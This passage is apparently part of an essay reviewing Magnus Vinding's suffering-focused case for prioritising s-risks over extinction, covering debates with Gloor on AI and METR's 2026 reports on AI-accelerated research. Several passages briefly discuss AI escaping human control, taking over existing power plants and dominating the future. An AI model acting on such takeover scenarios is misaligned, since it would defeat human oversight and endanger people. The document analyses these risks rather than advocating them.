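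But the high similarity figure largely reflects ignorance. When we know almost nothing about two civilizations, our best guesses about them will be similar even if the civilizations are very different. An astrobiologist objected that putting a number on such questions does not make anyone more certain of the answers, and that aliens might behave intelligently without feeling anything. In that case, human survival would prevent no alien suffering, and a utilitarian would have far more reason to want humanity to survive.

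### The case for preventing extinction

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that anyone can judge a future in space by extrapolating from the present. In their model, the future is good if each animal's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, and bad if it is weighted by the square root of that number, which makes small wild animals count for more.

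Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that powerful future beings will deliberately create far more happiness than misery. In their view, future people may come to share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or they may care about things we are indifferent to. Future people are much less likely to want exactly what we consider terrible, because that is a very specific set of preferences.

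This is a good reason to expect little deliberate cruelty, but incidental s-risks do not require any. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that harmful side effects could be devastating. They suggest that the happiness of minds designed to be happy might outweigh the resulting suffering, because minds built for work would not be designed to suffer as much as possible. But their argument works only if happiness can outweigh suffering, which the astronomical atrocity problem calls into question.

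They also doubt the common argument that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Indifferent or malicious beings would control most of the worst futures, and such beings are the least likely to decide against settling space. In their model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to decide later is worth only 0.07.

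Brauner and Grosse-Holz have better arguments for preventing extinction to offer people who are pessimistic about the future. If humanity dies out, aliens or an AI with arbitrary goals might settle space and do worse than humans would. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes, after which civilization might recover with worse values. They roughly estimate that preventing these smaller catastrophes adds about half as much long-term benefit as preventing extinction itself. Many efforts to prevent extinction also promote peace and international coordination.

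Even so, they concede that from the most skeptical suffering-focused position, work aimed narrowly at preventing extinction probably looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral". They make an exception for AI that escapes human control, since it might settle space itself. They also expect people with strongly suffering-focused views to prefer projects that improve the future without making survival the main goal. This preference is close to Vinding's own ranking, so the dispute is largely about how much weight suffering should get.

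### Does Vinding's view favor extinction?

In theory, Vinding's stronger claim can justify ending all sentient life. He accepts that it would be right to push a button that painlessly did this if the only alternative were for life to continue with extreme suffering, though he adds that it could be better still to let life continue without extreme suffering. He replies to critics that classical utilitarianism has an even less plausible implication. It would require us to push a button that tortured everyone for years and destroyed the world, if this created a new world with enough pleasure.

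In practice, Vinding firmly opposes any attempt to end humanity. Such an attempt would probably fail and leave behind a less stable, less cooperative and less compassionate world, in which terrible outcomes would be more likely. Humanity might also cause less suffering than whoever took its place. Vinding believes reducing suffering almost certainly requires a commitment to non-violence. He recommends an absolute ban on trying to destroy the world, even for people who care only about minimizing suffering.

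He is similarly cautious about opposing space colonization. If such opposition persuaded only compassionate people to stay on Earth, less compassionate people would settle space without them. Tomasik suggests a bargain in which people who worry about suffering let others settle space in exchange for stronger safeguards.

These are strong reasons not to cause extinction, but they do not determine how much effort to spend on preventing it. A person who accepts the stronger claim and expects a human future to increase suffering could oppose all violence and still give nothing to asteroid defense. The core claim is less restrictive because it allows other things to matter. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, for example, thinks no amount of bliss can justify allowing one being's lifelong torture, but he is also sure it would be wrong to seek even the painless destruction of life.

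### Similar priorities from other premises

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, proposes a rule for this situation without relying on a theory that minimizes suffering. He starts from the ethics of imposing risks on others. It seems right to drive a little too fast to get a badly injured person to the hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to endanger them in the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls this added pleasure a "pure benefit" because it does not relieve anything bad.

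He sees creating a vast, happy future as a similar case. The people who would suffer if things went badly cannot consent to the risk, and they would not benefit if things went well, because a very different future would contain different people. Knutsson concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it.

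The argument is more convincing against creating new populations than against preventing extinction. Saving the billions of people alive today from a deadly pandemic is more like the drive to the hospital than like providing a pure benefit. Knutsson counts their deaths as he would in any other disaster, without adding weight for the end of the species. He also considers it somewhat selfish for a group to secure its own survival by putting future beings at risk. By that standard, though, ordinary parents might need a justification too, since any child may suffer terribly or cause others to suffer.

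Forethought gives a different reason to look beyond survival. It says an action can improve the long-term future by making an existential catastrophe less likely or by making the future better if none occurs. Focusing only on preventing catastrophe would make sense if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the same high value. Forethought rejects that assumption, partly because different groups may end up controlling different shares of resources, and partly because decisions made this century about institutions or the rights of digital minds could last indefinitely.

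In one of its examples, a world government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction but permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. If the future without the government is worth 100 if humanity survives, its expected value is 99. With the government, the expected value is 95, so the government makes things worse overall even though it removes the extinction risk. The 5 percent loss need not involve suffering and could be a loss of freedom or cultural diversity. Vinding would also consider how the government affected the risk of extreme suffering, and he could reasonably accept the 5 percent loss if it made such suffering much less likely.

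## What does Vinding think should be done now?

Even someone who ranks s-risks above extinction has little reason to work on them unless the work can achieve something. Vinding addresses this with his two remaining premises, that few people are trying to prevent astronomical suffering and that more effort could make it less likely or less severe.

### Neglected, but is it tractable?

In chapter 14, Vinding attributes the neglect of s-risks partly to psychology. Human brains did not evolve to care about immense numbers of beings far from Earth. People also tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may assume they can steer the future well and overlook the risk that it goes terribly. Because so few people had worked on s-risks by 2020, he expected easy gains, above all from research into what to do. The field was so small that Vinding had ties to all three organizations he mentions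 to donors. He had co-founded one, was a friend of another's founder, and had received funding for his book from the third's parent organization.

Neglect alone does not make extra effort valuable, since people may neglect a problem because nobody knows how to solve it. Vinding notes that one of the three, the Center on Long-Term Risk, did not consider itself short of money at the time. This suggests that good researchers or good ideas were scarcer than donations.

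On tractability, Vinding claims that terrible futures are easier to avoid than a utopia is to create. He follows Althaus and Gloor, who argue that creating a utopia takes far more control over the future. The chapter supports this only with reasoning about how wide a range of futures would meet each goal, and gives no example of a project that has measurably lowered an s-risk.

The reasoning also leaves out how far a donation would change the odds. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an s-risk and a 10 percent chance of a utopia. Avoiding the s-risk is easy in the sense that it happens 99 times out of 100 without anyone's help. But a project that cuts the risk by a tenth changes the odds by only 0.1 percentage points, while one that makes utopia a tenth more likely changes them by a full point. Vinding can answer that 0.1 points matter more when the outcome is so bad, but that answer relies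 on the priority he gives to suffering and does not show that s-risks are easier to influence.

The problem is harder still if, as Vinding claims, many unrelated developments could each cause an s-risk, because preventing one would leave the others. Most donors are also more likely to compare s-risks with pandemics, where people already know some measures that work, than with utopia.

The broad agreement that hell scenarios are worth avoiding gives Vinding a better reason for optimism, although some respondents to the survey on eternal punishment would want such a scenario for people they consider evil.

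### Research, cooperation and concern for suffering

Vinding keeps his recommendations general because he thinks we know too little to aim at particular disasters. He wants more research on how s-risks might arise, which matter most and how to prevent them. He also wants research on how to make institutions take suffering seriously and what cosmology implies about suffering elsewhere in the universe. Since a single discovery could change the priorities, he urges researchers to draw on many fields and revise their plans as they learn. He warns them against piling one speculation on another until they feel sure of something nobody has tested. They also need to find safe ways of discussing s-risks, because careless publicity might make one more likely.

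Vinding recommends cooperation because people with very different values have reason to prevent the worst s-risks. Together they could put far more money and talent into prevention than suffering-focused people could alone. An aggressive campaign against other people's hopes for the future would put that support at risk.

Vinding considers promoting concern for suffering "uniquely robust", meaning that it should help under many assumptions about the future. People who care about suffering can respond to dangers nobody has foreseen, and their concern does some good even if humanity never leaves Earth. But a robust strategy may still help only a little. Greater concern would also do little to stop a ruler who wants victims to suffer, unless it led others to restrain that ruler.

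Donors who follow this strategy might give up a chance to help many farmed animals. Vinding quotes an estimate by Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, that $1,000 given to its top charities spares more than 4,000 animals from life on a factory farm. He treats the figure with caution, but thinks such a donation would do an enormous amount of good even if the true number were a tenth as large. He still prefers research and work that promotes concern for all suffering, partly because sympathy for farmed animals may not extend to wild animals or new kinds of beings.

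A donor who takes this advice gives up a benefit that someone has at least tried to measure for one that nobody can measure. Vinding also accepts Tomasik's argument that most ways of reducing suffering do not differ in value by several orders of magnitude after accounting for uncertainty and side effects. He therefore has grounds to prefer the speculative option, but not to claim that it is thousands of times better.

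He also ranks preventing s-risks above trying to abolish suffering on Earth through technology, a project associated with the philosopher David Pearce. Psychologists have found that people care more about helping 100 out of 100 individuals than 100 out of 1,000. Vinding thinks this bias makes abolishing all suffering on one planet seem more important than preventing much more suffering elsewhere.

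Vinding hopes to build a community with the knowledge, people and money to deal with specific risks once it understands them. He points out that an activist who recruits six others a year may do far more good than one who recruits four, and that the difference could be worth as much as a large donation. A community devoted to its own growth might never get around to preventing anything, but Vinding replies that people should act on their best current knowledge while they continue to study the question. His strategy still assumes that there will be time to use what the community builds, which is one reason the dispute about AI matters.

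Progress is also hard to judge because nobody can count the suffering that a policy will prevent centuries from now. In chapter 9 of *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding turns to proxies, measurable things that stand in for future suffering. For instance, hostility between states makes s-risks more likely, and researchers can find out whether a treaty reduces it. A proxy is useful only if it tracks future suffering, and nobody can check that yet.

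The same concern with strategy leads Vinding to warn that dogmatic opposition to space colonization could be "astronomically bad", because it might leave space to the less compassionate. This is an argument against one-sided abstention, but not against a treaty that restrains everyone equally. Deudney, who wants space expansion listed among the catastrophic threats to humanity, could accept Vinding's argument without changing his mind.

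### Why not concentrate on the worst scenarios?

If a few scenarios accounted for nearly all expected suffering, building general capacity might be a waste of effort. Baumann concluded that worst-case outcomes may well account for most expected suffering, but that it is unclear how concentrated future suffering will be.

Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* that even heavy concentration would not justify betting on a few scenarios. In a fat-tailed distribution, a small share of cases makes up a large share of the total. In the United States in 2007, for example, the richest 1 percent owned 35 percent of the wealth, while the bottom 60 percent owned less than 5 percent. But 1 percent of Americans is more than three million people, who made their money in many different industries.

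Word use is even more uneven. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, "the" accounts for around 7 percent of all words. Only 135 words, or 0.27 percent of the vocabulary, make up half the text. If sources of future suffering followed the same pattern, addressing half of the expected total would still mean working on 135 different problems.

Vinding adds that a broad strategy may do more good even when expected suffering is distributed very unevenly across sources. Suppose the largest source accounts for 7 percent of expected suffering. A project that reduces this source by a tenth prevents 0.7 percent of the total, while a project that reduces every source by 1 percent prevents 1 percent. If the narrow project could reduce its target by a fifth, it would prevent 1.4 percent, more than the broad one. Choosing between the strategies therefore requires some idea of how effective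 each one is, as well as how the suffering is distributed.

Uncertainty favors the broad strategy, because the worst source of suffering may be one nobody has thought of. Vinding compares choosing a single priority to drawing one of a hundred tickets in the hope that it is the longest. He thinks people tend to make this bet because they act on the hypothesis they find most plausible and ignore the rest. But he accepts that a fat tail is a reason to spend less on sources that contribute almost nothing.

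His comparison with words has a weakness, though, because sources of suffering may share a cause. If most of the 135 worst sources depended on who controls advanced AI and what goals it has, work on AI would address most of them at once.

### The dispute with Gloor over AI

Gloor made the case for such a focus in his essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote in 2016 and updated in January 2018. The argument runs roughly as follows:

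1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future.
2. AI research is moving towards systems that can pursue almost any goal, and there is no reason to think that human intelligence is the maximum.
3. Such systems will plausibly be better than humans at preserving themselves and their goals.
4. People who influence those goals, or install safeguards against the worst failures, could therefore affect the future for a very long time.
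5. Nobody knows how long the preparations will take, so they should begin early.

Vinding replied point by point in 2018, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. His main objection is that discussions of superintelligence confuse cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals in general, which also depends on tools, energy and culture. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster, though people might improve their technology more quickly. But many machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. He also observes that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth declined slightly.

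These limits are a reason to doubt that AI will make the whole economy grow explosively. They are less reassuring about the risk of AI taking control, because an AI system could cause an s-risk without more efficient power plants if it could take over the existing ones and build more over time.

Gloor cited AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi after less than 24 hours of practice at each. Vinding answered that people had spent decades developing the hardware and algorithms behind it. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, an older program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Vinding also noted that AlphaZero learned by trial and error in games that provide ready feedback, and he doubted that this kind of learning would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities.

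Vinding's other main objection is that Gloor moves between two claims. The first is that biological humans will not control most of the future, which Vinding finds very plausible. The second is that altruists should concentrate on scenarios in which software rapidly accelerates growth, or on a few AI systems that might determine everything. Vinding argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Gloor's definition does allow for AI spread across several interacting systems, so it doesn't require a single all-powerful machine.

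### Vinding's doubts about a fast takeoff

Vinding expects AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, to be gradual. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), he points out that most economists expected growth to slow, that scientific progress seemed to have slowed already, and that Moore's law, the long trend towards denser computer chips, was nearing its end. He acknowledges that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew exponentially from 2012 to 2018, but says this growth did not appear to have continued. Developers have since trained far larger models, so that part of his case has not held up.

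In an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, with a new edition in 2024), Vinding also questions whether machines that design better machines must set off an intelligence explosion. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel used computers to design faster chips, which helped it design the next ones, yet its growth slowed as the company got bigger. Vinding argues that even if a million times as many agents wrote software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. In a later essay, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022), he calls imminent or sudden change "quite unlikely" and says that AI could take many decades or even centuries to become dominant.

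Two reports from November 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provide a test of these expectations. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined internal data from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

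The size of the speed-up is uncertain. According to Lorica, estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, METR had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

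In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and measured each task's length by how long human testers took to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

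Models did much worse when the work required judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This partly supports Vinding's 2018 claim that accessible feedback is important, but he underestimated how much machines could learn when such feedback is available.

METR's findings do not settle whether progress will keep accelerating. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

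Davidson's reasoning bears on Vinding's point about bottlenecks. Better AI supplies more research labor, which can produce still better AI. If the extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power, the strongest bottleneck views are wrong. But the shortage could still come later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger models, which need more computing power to train.

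Vinding's suggestion that the transition could take many decades now looks much less likely, at least for AI research. His argument that an economy-wide explosion would run into physical limits is still open, since one company can double its rate of progress while the world economy grows as usual. He wrote this before METR's findings. As of July 2026, the newest AI essay on his website was from June 2024.

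### What if AI does dominate the future?

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding also argues, without relying on a slow takeoff, that technical safety work need not be the best way to improve the future even if AI dominates it. The phrase "dominated by AI" covers software that holds power, emulations of human brains, and humans who gradually replace their biology with technology. Fast progress could also be spread over many systems that grow together like an economy, which he thinks is considerably more likely than one system pulling ahead.

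Anyone hoping to influence a single dominant system has to guess in advance which one it will be. If power is spread out, laws, institutions and shared values may affect many systems at once. Vinding therefore considers broad work on institutions and values, along with keeping money and people in reserve, among the most promising ways to influence AI. He does not call technical safety work a mistake.

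METR's findings create a timing problem for this argument, though they don't refute it. Values and institutions usually change slowly, so a movement that needs thirty years to gain influence may be too late. Vinding says slow scenarios may deserve more attention anyway, because people have a better chance of influencing them and are less likely to do accidental harm. If the stakes are equal and effort is three times as effective in slow scenarios, those scenarios should get priority as long as their probability is above 25 percent. This priority becomes harder to defend as a fast takeoff becomes more likely.

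For the same reason, Vinding wrote in June 2024 that it was highly uncertain whether any realistic pause in AI development would be beneficial overall. He cited Tomasik's estimate of a 52 percent probability that AI under human control would result in less suffering than AI outside human control. If human control is almost as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it, a pause that preserves human control is not an obvious priority for someone focused on suffering. Vinding considers it about as urgent to prevent horrific outcomes under human control as under AI control.

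A pause could preserve human control, but it would also give people more time for the research and movement-building that Vinding recommends. He does not weigh this benefit in the essay. If AI is advancing as fast as METR's reports suggest, the extra time would be very important to his strategy.

In a later forum post, one writer argued that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are well placed to reduce s-risks. This is plausible, since they already study how an AI system's goals can go wrong, and some work for the companies that build the most advanced systems. Vinding could agree without accepting Gloor's broader conclusion. In 2024, Vinding listed safety work aimed at the worst AI outcomes among what he considered more promising than a pause. He also recommends spreading concern for suffering, and persuading alignment researchers to take s-risks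 seriously would do this among people who may have unusual influence over the next few years.
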